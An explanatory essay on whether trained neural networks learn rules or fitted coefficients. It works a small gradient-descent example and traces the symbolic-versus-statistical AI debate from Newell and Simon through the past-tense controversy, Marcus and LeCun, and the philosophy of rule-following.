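# Rules or fitted coefficients: what deep learning learns, and the dispute between symbolic and statistical AI

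## Two ways to make a computer solve a problem

Deep learning is the method behind most of today's artificial intelligence, from speech recognition to chatbots. It uses neural networks, which are long calculations containing many adjustable numbers called weights. A computer changes the weights little by little until the results match a collection of examples. Deep learning is now the dominant form of statistical AI, the family of methods that estimate a system's behaviour from data. The older family, symbolic AI, builds systems from discrete symbols and explicit rules for manipulating them. People usually write these rules by hand.

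Researchers have disagreed for decades about what a trained network is. One camp regards it as a fitted curve, like the line a student draws through measurements on graph paper but with far more coefficients, which are the network's weights. The other camp thinks training can discover rules and step-by-step procedures that nobody wrote down. The disagreement is easy to misunderstand, but a problem small enough to work by hand clears up much of the confusion.

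### A program and a network

Suppose a computer should turn 1 into 2, 2 into 4, 3 into 6 and 4 into 8. A programmer looks at the four pairs, sees doubling, and writes:

```
def answer(x):
    return 2 * x
```

In conventional programming, the programmer works out the rule and writes it as code. This works only when someone can state the rule. A beginners' tutorial, Google's *Say hello to the "Hello, World" of machine learning*, gives the example of a fitness tracker. A few lines of code can classify a speed below 4 as walking, a speed below 12 as running, and anything faster as cycling. But if the tracker also has to recognize golf, it is hard to see what condition on speed would do that.

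In machine learning, people instead supply the inputs together with the right answers, and an automatic procedure searches for a relation between them. For the doubling problem, the simplest network has one input x, one weight w, and one output, w times x. If the weight starts at 0 (in practice it would start at a random value), the network outputs 0 for all four inputs, and the misses are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Training needs an error measure, or loss, that turns the misses into a single number. A common loss is the average of the squared misses, which here is (4 + 16 + 36 + 64) / 4 = 30.

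What should happen to the weight? The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *microgpt*, explains the next step as a nudge: if this number goes up a little, does the error rise or fall, and by how much? For the four pairs the error works out at 7.5 × (w − 2)², and its slope, the gradient, is 15 × (w − 2). At w = 0 the slope is −30, so raising the weight by 0.01 lowers the error by about 0.3. Gradient descent moves the weight a small step downhill, measures the slope again, and repeats. With steps of 0.02 times the slope, the run goes like this:

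| Steps taken | Weight | Error on the four pairs | Output for x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 14.7 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 1.314 | 3.5 | 6.57 |
| 20 | 1.998 | 0.00002 | 9.99 |

The last row is almost exactly doubling. Google's tutorial gets a similar near miss when it trains a one-unit network on six pairs from y = 3x + 1. After 500 passes through the data, the network outputs slightly more than 31 for x = 10, where the right answer is 31. The tutorial's explanation, that neural networks deal in probabilities, doesn't fit this network, which computes a straight line and uses no probabilities. Only one line best fits six points that lie exactly on a line, so the likelier reason is that training stopped before the weights reached their best values.

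Useful networks have many units arranged in layers. A typical unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. Without that last step, any stack of layers would reduce to one straight-line formula. The unit's output becomes an input to the next layer. The chapter *What is deep learning* in the textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes training at this scale as the same loop. The weights start out random, the loss measures how far the outputs are from their targets, and each weight moves slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the error and computes the slope for every weight in one pass.

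Karpathy's *microgpt* trains a small language model in 200 lines of code. The network has 4,192 weights and learns from about 32,000 first names to predict the next letter. The loss starts near 3.3, the value for random guessing among 27 symbols, and falls to about 2.37 after 1,000 steps. The network then produces new names such as "karia" and "vialan". Large commercial models have hundreds of billions of weights and much more engineering, but according to Karpathy the core algorithm is the same.

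A low error on the training examples is weak evidence of success, because a system that merely stored the examples would score perfectly. Researchers therefore keep some data out of training and test the system on it. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. *Dataset splitting*, a University of Cambridge course handbook, justifies the split by pointing out that some form of lookup would be enough if the training data contained every possible input.

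### Many curves through four points

Here are three ways to get all four doubling pairs right. One is a table with four rows. It has no answer for x = 5. Another is y = 2x, which gives 10. The third is a whole family of curves:

y = 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)

At x = 1, 2, 3 or 4, one of the brackets is zero, so the extra term vanishes and the curve passes exactly through the data for any value of c. At x = 5, the brackets multiply to 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, so the answer is 10 + 24c, which is 34 when c = 1 and −14 when c = −1. With a suitable c, the prediction for x = 5 can be any number, and the error on the training data is still zero.

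A held-out pair (5, 10) would rule out every curve in the family except the one with c = 0. But multiplying the extra term by (x − 5) gives a new family that passes through all five points and equals 12 + 120c at x = 6. The same can be done after each new point, so adding data never rules out every alternative.

Deep learning has made this old difficulty about induction a practical one, because large networks often have far more weights than they need to fit their data. *Fit without fear* (2021) argues that when many functions fit the training data perfectly, the data cannot explain why one generalizes and another doesn't. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses the term inductive bias for whatever favors one of these functions over the others. It distinguishes this from regularization, which gives up some fit for a simpler solution and can be wise when the data are noisy. *On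 the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) shows points that come from a cubic curve plus small random errors. A degree-8 polynomial fits the points more closely than a cubic does but generalizes worse, because it also fits the errors.

The network's design broke the tie in the run above. A network that can only compute w times x cannot produce the wiggly curves, so doubling was the only perfect fit available to it. A model can produce them if it computes a sum of a constant, x, x², x³ and x⁴, each with its own coefficient. This model has five adjustable numbers and only four points to fit. If all five coefficients start at zero, gradient descent, run to the end, settles on the perfect fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. For the family of curves above, that sum is 4 − 200c + 4402c², which is smallest at c ≈ 0.023. The resulting curve gives about 10.55 at x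 = 5.

Training here favours the wiggly curve over y = 2x because the curve's coefficients have a smaller sum of squares (about 1.7, compared with 4). Writing the same curves in a different way can change which one training favours. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) analyses curves built from Legendre polynomials, a standard set of building blocks in which the higher-degree pieces need larger coefficients to have the same overall size. Gradient descent then favours low-degree curves. Whether training finds the rule a person would have chosen depends on the network's design and the training procedure as well as on the examples, and for a large network nobody can work out the answer with a short calculation.

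### The number 2

The weight that gradient descent produced is a fitted coefficient, since a procedure adjusted it to reduce an error. It is also the entire content of the rule "double the input", and the same 2 appears in the programmer's code. Nothing about the number itself makes it only a coefficient or only a rule.

Science has many such cases. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, the computer scientist Peter Norvig gives the example of Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between two masses is G times their product divided by the square of the distance. Physicists estimate G statistically from experiments with measurement error, so by Norvig's definition the law is a trained model, though few people would deny that it is still a law. Hand-written programs contain such numbers too. The speeds 4 and 12 in the fitness tracker could equally have come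 from a fitting procedure.

A network contains only numbers, but it can still learn a rule. A formula, in turn, can merely store examples, since a cubic with four free coefficients can pass through any four outputs, even random ones. Whether a network has learned a rule depends on how its numbers work together and what the whole calculation does with inputs outside the training data. This is easy to see when there is one weight, but takes experiments when there are billions.

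### Terms for what a network might contain

A *lookup table* stores input-output pairs and gives no answer for an input it does not contain. Norvig's example is handshakes among US Supreme Court justices. If each of n justices shakes hands with every other, there are n(n − 1)/2 handshakes. A table for n from 0 to 9 describes the same function over that range, but only the formula also works if Congress adds a tenth justice (45 handshakes).

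A *heuristic* is a shortcut that gives the right answer, or narrows it down, for only some inputs. For doubling a number, "if the input ends in 5, the answer ends in 0" is a heuristic that is always true but doesn't help with 38. An *algorithm* is a step-by-step procedure that gives the right answer for every input of a given kind. An example is the schoolbook method of doubling each digit from right to left and carrying when the result is more than 9.

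A *rule* is a general relation between variables that holds for all their values, such as "the output is twice the input". An algorithm is one way to apply a rule, and there may be several. For example, a number can be doubled by multiplying it by two or by adding it to itself. There is a philosophical literature on what it takes for a network to *have* a rule, beyond behaving as if it had one.

*Generalization* is correct performance on inputs that were not in the training data. It comes in degrees, and test results depend heavily on which inputs are chosen. The curve with c ≈ 0.023 is off by about half a unit at x = 5 but by more than 68 at x = 10. A big enough collection of heuristics might also pass a test on inputs similar to the training data but fail on much larger numbers.

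A *representation* is the pattern of numbers inside a network that carries information about its input. The choice of representation can make a task easy or hard. *Deep Learning with Python* gives the example of a colour image, which a computer can store as amounts of red, green and blue or as hue, saturation and value. Picking out the red pixels is simpler in the red-green-blue format, while making the picture less saturated is simpler in the hue-saturation-value format.

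A *probe* is a small model trained to extract a given fact from a network's internal representation. Suppose a network takes number words and outputs their doubles, so that "three" yields 6. A probe might take the numbers in a middle layer and report whether the input was odd. If it succeeds, that layer contains the information, but the network may not use it. An *intervention* changes part of the network's internal state to see whether the output changes as predicted. A researcher could feed in "three", overwrite the middle layer with the pattern that normally goes with "seven", and see whether the output switches from 6 to 14. If it does, the rest of the calculation depends on that pattern. Another kind of intervention, ablation, removes a component to see what stops working.

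### What the dispute is about

In these terms, the dispute involves two questions. The first is whether the solution that training finds is something like a table, a collection of heuristics, or an algorithm. The second is whether designers must build symbols and rules into a system, or whether a network can learn them from examples.

Even introductory texts differ on what training finds. *Deep Learning with Python* describes machine learning as a search for useful representations and rules. Karpathy writes that his name-generating model "doesn't learn explicit rules" and that it learns a probability distribution that happens to reflect them. Yet his 2017 essay *Software 2.0* described training as a search through a space of programs, with the finished program written in weights instead of code. These descriptions may be compatible, but they show that someone can know exactly how training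 works without knowing what it produces. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay from 2026, discusses a small network trained on an arithmetic task. Early in training it behaved as if it had memorized the examples, and later it had an algorithm that also worked on held-out ones. Both solutions fitted the training data about equally well, so a researcher couldn't use the training error to tell which one the network contained, but could use held-out examples and ablations.

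In their 2022 essay *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, the philosopher Jacob Browning and the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun focus on what designers must build into an AI system. They point out that symbolic reasoning demands exactness. For example, (3 − 2) − 1 equals 0, but moving the brackets to give 3 − (2 − 1) changes the answer to 2. They describe the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as holding that a system that doesn't start with symbol manipulation will never acquire it, and as recommending that engineers add a hand-coded symbolic module to a network. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, for the opposite view, that a network can learn to use symbols correctly without such a module. Combining networks with symbolic modules is difficult partly because gradient descent needs a slope to follow, and a module that jumps from one discrete symbol to another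 doesn't provide one.

Browning and LeCun also explain why the two sides draw different conclusions from the same failure. They read Marcus as assuming that symbolic reasoning is all or nothing, so that a network's mistakes show it isn't reasoning with symbols at all. Someone who thinks the ability comes in degrees will see the same mistakes as a sign of partial success.

Answering one question doesn't settle the other. Someone could accept that training sometimes finds a true algorithm and still want hand-written rules in any system where an occasional error is intolerable. Someone else could think that today's networks mostly contain heuristics and still expect better training to produce rules without built-in symbols.

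## Symbolic and statistical AI from the 1950s to the 2020s

### The symbol system hypothesis

For the first two decades of AI, most of the field's leaders expected a thinking machine to work by manipulating symbols. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had been writing problem-solving programs since the mid-1950s, turned this expectation into a hypothesis that evidence could refute. Their paper *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976) defines a symbol as a physical pattern, such as a string of bits in memory, that can combine with others into an expression. A physical symbol system is a machine that holds expressions and has processes for creating, changing, copying and destroying them. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or act in ways that depend on the object. Some expressions designate processes, which the system can carry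 out, as a computer does when it runs a stored program.

They hypothesized that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that people could organize any large enough symbol system to be generally intelligent. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a human being, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system.

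Newell and Simon cited programs as evidence for sufficiency. Early chess programs counted as successes if they played legal moves with some sign of purpose, and within ten or fifteen years programs were competing with serious amateurs. The evidence for necessity came from psychology, where researchers recorded people thinking aloud as they worked on a problem and then wrote programs that went through similar steps. Newell and Simon also counted the lack of a specific rival theory as evidence, but the rivals they considered, behaviourism and Gestalt psychology, were fairly easy to beat because they were too vague to run on a computer.

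They added a second hypothesis, that symbol systems solve problems by search. A problem consists of a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates. In chess, checkmate is easy to test for, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves. A program therefore must generate many moves and use rough measures of a position to decide which to pursue.

A neural network that behaved intelligently wouldn't by itself refute the necessity claim, because someone might examine its workings and find that it stored and manipulated symbols.

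### Expert systems

Expert systems applied the symbolic approach to professional knowledge. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It had several hundred rules that its builders worked out with specialists. One rule was roughly that if the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*. The program started from a possible conclusion, looked for rules that could establish it, and prompted the doctor for any missing facts. If two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, MYCIN combined them as 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8.

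This worked well within MYCIN's specialty. In a blind evaluation in 1979, outside experts judged 65% of its recommendations for ten meningitis cases acceptable, a higher share than for any of the Stanford faculty members in the comparison. But the program had no medical knowledge beyond its rules. The AI pioneer John McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that if a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of cholera long before then.

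This is what critics meant by calling expert systems brittle. A programmer could add a rule about cholera, but someone had to foresee each case. Browning and LeCun describe the resulting "knowledge acquisition bottleneck", in which turning expertise into rules was slow and expensive, and many everyday concepts were too vague to define. Symbolic AI ran into commercial trouble in the late 1980s. According to *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, a short history of the dispute, this was partly because it depended on specialized LISP computers that personal computers made obsolete.

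### The perceptron and its limits

Neural networks are as old as symbolic AI, and at first the two weren't opposed. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that simplified neurons could carry out logical operations. The split came with Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron in the late 1950s, which learned from examples. A perceptron unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. A simple procedure changes the weights and threshold after each mistake.

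Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) proved that such units could not compute certain simple functions, however long they trained. The best-known example is "exactly one of these two inputs is on". When both inputs are off, the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so the threshold t can't be negative. When only one input is on, the unit must fire, so each of the two weights must exceed t. But then the weights add up to more than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on, when it should stay off.

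An extra layer solves the problem. One middle unit can detect "at least one is on", another "both are on", and the output unit can subtract the second from the first. In 1969 there was no generally accepted way to train the middle units. Interest and funding declined, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Papert later wrote in *One AI or Many?*, published by The Daily Papert, that people had read the book as proof that neural networks were dead, when it had shown something much weaker about one class of them. He also admitted that the book misleadingly suggested that this class was the heart of the subject.

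In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train the middle layers of a neural network. *Parallel Distributed Processing*, published in two volumes the same year, made connectionism a major movement in cognitive science. Connectionists model thinking with networks of simple units instead of rules over symbols. One chapter addressed the English past tense, which looked like a very strong case for rules.

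### A network learns the past tense

Children learning English often say "came" and "went" at first, then start saying "comed" and "goed", and return to the correct forms over several years. They can also form the past tense of an invented verb, turning "rick" into "ricked". They can't have memorized "ricked" or "goed" from adults, so many linguists concluded that the children had learned a rule.

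Rumelhart and McClelland offered another explanation in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), using a honeycomb as an analogy. A rule can describe the honeycomb's hexagons, but the hexagons form because balls of wax press on each other, and the wax contains no statement of the rule. They set out to show that a network could likewise produce the children's pattern of speech without containing a stated rule.

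The network took the sounds of a verb as input and produced the sounds of its past tense. Its units could only be on or off, so it needed a code for the order of sounds. Rumelhart and McClelland broke each word into overlapping triples, called Wickelphones after the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren. With # marking the edge of a word, "came" consists of #-k-ay, k-ay-m and ay-m-#. But 35 sounds make 35³ = 42,875 triples even without word edges, and connecting every possible input triple to every output triple would have taken about two billion weights.

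They therefore coded features of sounds. One unit might stand for "interrupted consonant, then vowel, then interrupted consonant", which fits k-ay-m and many other triples. Removing redundant combinations left them with 460 of these Wickelfeatures for the input and 460 for the output, with 460 × 460 = 211,600 weights between them. They also blurred the code by switching on many similar features, so that what the network learned about one verb would carry over to others.

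Each output unit added up the weights from the active inputs and came on with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(total − threshold)/T)),

where T controls how random the response is. If a unit was off when it should have been on, the training procedure added 1 to every weight from an active input and lowered the threshold by 1. It made the opposite changes if the unit was on when it should have been off. This was Rosenblatt's old perceptron procedure, and the network had no middle layer.

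A smaller network in the same chapter shows why such a system might go through the children's stages. It had eight inputs and eight outputs. Each input pattern had one active unit from 1–3, one from 4–6, and either 7 or 8. The rule was to keep the first two and swap 7 with 8, so 2-4-7 became 2-4-8. The one exception was 1-4-7, which stayed the same. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on the exception and one regular pattern, and it got each output unit right about 90% of the time. Then they trained it on all 18 patterns. After ten rounds it was applying the rule to the exception, because 17 of the 18 patterns pushed the shared weights toward the rule. After 500 rounds it handled both almost perfectly.

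The full experiment followed the same plan, starting with ten passes through ten common verbs, eight of them irregular. Rumelhart and McClelland then added 410 verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained the network on all 420 for another 190 passes. Performance on the common irregular verbs dropped right after the new verbs were added. For about 20 passes the network favoured forms like "gived" over "gave", and then it slowly recovered. By the end it made almost no errors on the 420 training verbs.

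The test of generalization used 86 less common verbs that the network had never seen. It produced some irregular forms by analogy, including "wept" and "clung", though "weeped" and "clinged" also passed the threshold for a response. For the 72 regular verbs, the results were:

| Forms that passed the threshold | Number of verbs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct form | 48 | |
| The correct form and a wrong one | 12 | mail: "mailed", "membled"; tour: "toured", "toureder" |
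| Only wrong forms | 6 | type: "typted"; slip: "slept"; hug: "hug" |
| None | 6 | jump, pump, soak, warm, trail, glare |

### Pinker and Prince's objections

Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied at length in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988). They praised the model for being precise enough to test but argued that it failed. They counted 24 of the 72 regular verbs as failures (33%), including 20 serious ones (28% of the total). Rumelhart and McClelland had emphasized that the correct form passed the threshold for 60 of the 66 verbs that got any response. Both counts come from the same table, but they differ in how they treat verbs with two candidates and verbs with none. Leaving out the verbs with none makes the network look better than it was, since any adult English speaker can produce the past tense of "jump".

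Pinker and Prince attributed such failures to the network's lack of variables. The regular rule adds an ending to a stem, whatever the stem sounds like. The network had nothing that stood for "any stem", only weights tied to particular sounds, so it could fail on a new verb that shared too few features with the training verbs or shared them with the wrong ones. English speakers, by contrast, add "-ed" to an invented verb that resembles no English word, such as "ploamph", as readily as to an ordinary-sounding one like "plip".

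They also found faults in the sound code. The Australian language Oykangand has the words *albal* ("straight") and *albalbal* ("ramrod straight"), which contain the same set of triples, so the code represents them identically. "Slit" and "silt" sound similar but have no triples in common. The network could also learn to reverse words, turning "brag" into "garb", as easily as to copy them, though no human language forms words by reversal.

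Critics also objected more broadly that the network treated the past tense in isolation. The "-ed" ending is pronounced differently in "walked", "jogged" and "patted", and the same three pronunciations appear in adjectives such as "hooked", "horned" and "talented". Plurals and possessives follow a parallel pattern. A rule system can encode the sound pattern once and use it everywhere, whereas separate networks would each have to learn it. The network also received only sounds, so it could not give "break" and "brake" different past tenses.

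The most damaging objection was that children's vocabularies don't change the way the network's training data did. The share of regular verbs in that data jumped from 20% to 80% just before the network began to overgeneralize. Pinker and Prince checked records of several children's speech and found that regular verbs stayed near half of their vocabulary throughout. Plurals also show that overgeneralization doesn't require a jump in the share of regular words. Most English nouns are regular from the start, yet one boy said "feet" nine times in the recordings, beginning at age two, before he said "foots" at three.

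They also sketched a symbolic learner that compares pairs such as "tip/tipped" and "walk/walked", extracts a candidate rule, and strengthens it with each new example. When candidate rules compete, this learner also starts producing errors like "speaked". So a child's progression from correct forms to errors and back doesn't by itself show whether the child uses rules or connections.

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, made a more general case that year that thought needs representations built from reusable parts.

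### What later models did

Some of these objections applied only to the 1986 design, and others to any network without built-in rules. Researchers could tell which were which by building better networks. In 1991 Brian MacWhinney and Jared Leinbach replaced the triples with a template that gave each sound its own slot, and added middle layers. Symbolic learners improved too. In *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs* (1994), Ling used a program that builds decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the sounds in a word. It generalized to unseen verbs better than the networks in his comparison. Because the program learned from examples, this result supported symbolic methods but not hand-written rules.

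The debate also extended to how people form the past tense. Pinker and his colleagues came to believe that regular forms come from a rule and irregular ones from memory. In *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, McClelland and Patterson drew three predictions from this theory: children should acquire the regular ending suddenly, the ending should apply regardless of a verb's sound or meaning, and brain damage should be able to disrupt the rule separately. They argued that the evidence favoured a single network, which predicts the opposite in each case. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had won. They thought the model's lasting effect was to turn language research towards the statistics of what people hear and say.

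Modern networks then removed the objection about accuracy. Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell (2018) trained a network that reads a verb and writes its past tense one sound at a time. It got about 99% of unseen regular verbs right. A year later Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater retrained the network from different random starting weights and gave it invented verbs. Its answers matched people's better in some runs than in others, and even the combined answers from all the runs matched less well than those of an older rule-based model.

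Pinker and Prince were right about the network they examined, but its error rate was a poor guide to what networks could learn. The later results leave open whether a network that handles almost every regular verb has something that works like a variable for "any stem".

### Prediction and explanation

While psychologists argued about verbs, engineers were replacing rules with statistics. Researchers at IBM led the change in speech recognition in the 1970s, and around 1990 they did the same for translation. To translate a French sentence f, their system looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

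P(e) × P(f | e).

The first factor is the probability of e as a piece of English, and the second is the probability that a translator would turn e into f. IBM estimated both from text, mainly the bilingual proceedings of the Canadian parliament, without needing a hand-written grammar of French.

Spell-checking is a simpler example, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). Older spell-checkers used rules about likely mistakes, such as swapped letters. A search company with enough users can instead look at how people correct themselves. If users search for "teh book" and then "the book", the program can learn the correction without a rule.

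Noam Chomsky objected to this kind of success at a symposium at MIT in 2011. He said that the statistical approach counts a model as successful if it approximates unanalysed data, and that this was a new idea of success in science. In an interview the next year, he imagined replacing a physics department with endless videos of what happens outside the window. He said a big computer might use them to predict the next scene quite well, but nobody would have learned any physics.

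Norvig began his reply, the essay that treats Newton's law as a trained model, by noting that search engines, speech recognition and translation systems all relied on trained models. He also answered Chomsky's argument in *Syntactic Structures* (1957) that statistics can't distinguish "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from the same words in reverse order, since neither had ever occurred in English. Norvig cited a simple statistical model by Fernando Pereira, trained on newspaper text, that gave the grammatical sentence a probability about 200,000 times higher than the reversed one. He granted that nobody can understand a model with billions of parameters by reading them one at a time, but said researchers could still learn from where it succeeds and fails.

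Pereira's result refutes the specific claim about the two sentences. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about explanation, because an accurate probability doesn't explain why English has the structure it has. Norvig's better point is that prediction and explanation can support each other, and that there is little reason to trust a theory of language as an explanation if it predicts little.

The same disagreement later appeared inside connectionism. *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism* (Guest and Martin, 2025) divides the movement at about 2010, when large networks became practical. Classical connectionists built models to explore what their theories implied. James McClelland wrote in 2009 that a good fit to the data never proves a model is the true explanation. Guest and Martin contrast this with modern researchers who equate understanding the brain with predicting as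 much of the data as possible. The past-tense network belongs to the older tradition, since it was meant to show that a theory without explicit rules could account for how children talk. By the newer standard, a network can count as a success before anyone knows how it works, which is close to what Chomsky had complained about.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into a system. This is satisfying and helps for a while, but then general methods that make better use of growing computing power overtake these systems. His examples include speech recognition, where statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and computer vision, where networks replaced hand-designed edge detectors. He also cites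 the programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go.

Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" names two methods that scale with computing power, learning and search, though people often cite it as a victory for networks over symbols. Newell and Simon had put search at the centre of symbolic AI, and the chess program Deep Blue relied on it. Sutton criticises the use of hand-written knowledge about particular subjects. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that people still supplied such knowledge, but now through the design of networks. Networks for images, for example, reuse the same weights across the picture because their designers knew that an object looks much the same wherever it appears.

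### Marcus and LeCun in 2022

By the end of the 2010s, deep learning dominated AI, and its critics were asking what it still lacked. In 2019 OpenAI showed a robot hand solving a Rubik's Cube. As *A Smoldering Conflict Flares* recounts, Marcus pointed out that a conventional algorithm had worked out the moves, while a neural network controlled the fingers. Others answered that a network could have learned to work out the moves too.

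In a March 2022 Nautilus essay, Marcus wrote that manipulating symbols involves both having codes that stand for things and processing them with operations that work on any value, as in algebra. He cited a competition to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by a score of three to one. He proposed combining symbolic AI with deep learning.

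Browning and LeCun replied that critics had mistaken solvable problems for fundamental limits before. In the 1960s the supposed limit was computing functions like "exactly one input is on", and later it was the difficulty of training and then the need for hand-labelled data. They agreed that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols, but suggested that this skill is a cultural invention that people acquire through a more general ability to learn, and that machines could do the same. They thought that forcing all reasoning through a built-in symbolic module would create a bottleneck.

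In *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus welcomed the agreement about symbols as a major concession, since LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had called in 2015 for replacing rule-based symbol manipulation with operations on large lists of numbers. Marcus also denied holding the all-or-nothing view that Browning and LeCun attributed to him. He had written in 2001 that symbol manipulation might be learnable, though he thought it unlikely. He would still call a network that learned to manipulate symbols a hybrid, because how a system acquires a mechanism is separate from which mechanism it uses.

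Marcus gives several kinds of evidence for building in some structure. Simple networks had failed to learn parts of symbol manipulation. In his own experiments, infants picked up abstract patterns and extended them to new examples. Built-in structure had also helped deep learning itself, as in LeCun's networks for images. The infant studies show that children generalize early, but not whether they were born with symbols or with something that lets them learn symbols quickly, and Marcus allows for both. His argument is stronger when he says that deep learning's past successes are weak evidence that it will overcome the next obstacle. His own example of a lasting failure, a model called Minerva that struggled to multiply four-digit numbers, has the same weakness, since newer systems far outperform Minerva.

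Marcus sorted systems by whether they have symbol manipulation from the start, can acquire it from suitable training, or can't fully acquire it. He put the networks of 2022 in the last group, with some reservations. Browning and LeCun thought networks were already learning it.

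## What it means for a network to have a rule

Marcus and LeCun disagreed about whether networks were learning to manipulate symbols. Correct outputs can't settle the question, because a network could produce them in several ways. Philosophers faced the same problem with people who speak English fluently but can't state its grammar.

### Fitting and guiding

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, distinguished behaviour that fits a rule, meaning that the rule describes it correctly, from behaviour that a rule guides, meaning that the rule helps to cause it. Quine imagined two schools in Denmark that teach boys English from different grammars, one based on Latin and the other on the work of the linguist Otto Jespersen. The two grammars allow the same sentences, and the boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit every boy's speech, but each guides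 only the boys who studied it. The speech of native English speakers also fits both grammars, although neither guides it.

Quine held that a rule guides only someone who knows it and can state it. Noam Chomsky and his followers thought native speakers unconsciously follow one particular set of rules, so a grammar could be wrong even if it allowed all the right sentences. Quine asked what evidence could show this. Suppose one grammar divides the string ABC into AB and C, and another divides it into A and BC. If both allow the same strings, no record of which strings people accept will favour either. Asking people which division is correct doesn't help, since the linguists haven't explained what the question means. Quine thought the evidence might come from other behaviour, such as which transformations of a sentence people accept. *Quine and Chomsky* maintains, against what it calls the general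 consensus, that Chomsky never adequately answered Quine.

A neural network is in much the same position as the native speaker. Its weights contain no written statement of a rule, and even a chatbot that can recite the rules of addition may add numbers in some other way. Quine's strict sense of guidance is therefore of little use for networks. The notion in between is the relevant one for the dispute about them, and applying it requires the evidence Quine asked for.

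### Block's table machine

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes an imaginary machine that can hold a sensible conversation for an hour. Only finitely many sequences of sentences can be typed in that time, so a large team of programmers lists all those in which one party always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

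The machine gives sensible replies to whatever the judge types, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because a programmer thought of every clever remark it makes. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, and that looking up every reply doesn't qualify. He doesn't conclude that all intelligent beings must work the way humans do.

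*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's lookup-table machine, not its internal process, shows its lack of intelligence. The table runs out after an hour, but Block points out that programmers could in principle prepare a longer one for any fixed length of time. The table's size is a bigger problem. If the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, ten turns would allow 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, conversations. No real computer could store them all, so a real machine that talked sensibly for an hour would need a far more compact method, though its behaviour alone wouldn't show which one it used.

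### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke raised a related problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines a function called "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum the person has ever done fits both addition and quus, but for 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. Kripke asks what makes it true that the person was adding all along. Their past answers don't settle this, because finitely many answers always fit more than one rule, as with the curves through four points. Kripke argues that it doesn't help to say the person would have answered 125 if asked, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. If dispositions determined the rule, someone who regularly forgets to carry would be computing some other function perfectly rather than adding badly.

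A researcher can simply run a network on 68 and 57, but the problem about mistakes remains. A network that gets 990 sums out of 1,000 right could be adding with ten errors, or flawlessly computing a function that differs from addition in ten places. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss a network that nearly matches a simple algorithm and would exactly match a more complicated one that included its mistakes. They suggest that the simple algorithm may still explain more, since it may predict other cases better.

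*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. Its answers might fit both a rule about pointy and floppy ears and a rule about slit and round pupils. Testing it on a picture of a floppy-eared dog with slit pupils would show which rule its answer fits, but not what inside the network causes that answer.

### One cause behind many abilities

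In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a criterion based on causes. A simple language with ten names and ten predicates has 100 sentences, such as "John is bald" and "Harry is happy". One theory of the language lists the meaning of each sentence separately. Another has 21 parts: an entry for each name and predicate, and a rule for combining them. Both theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, so both fit anyone who understands the language.

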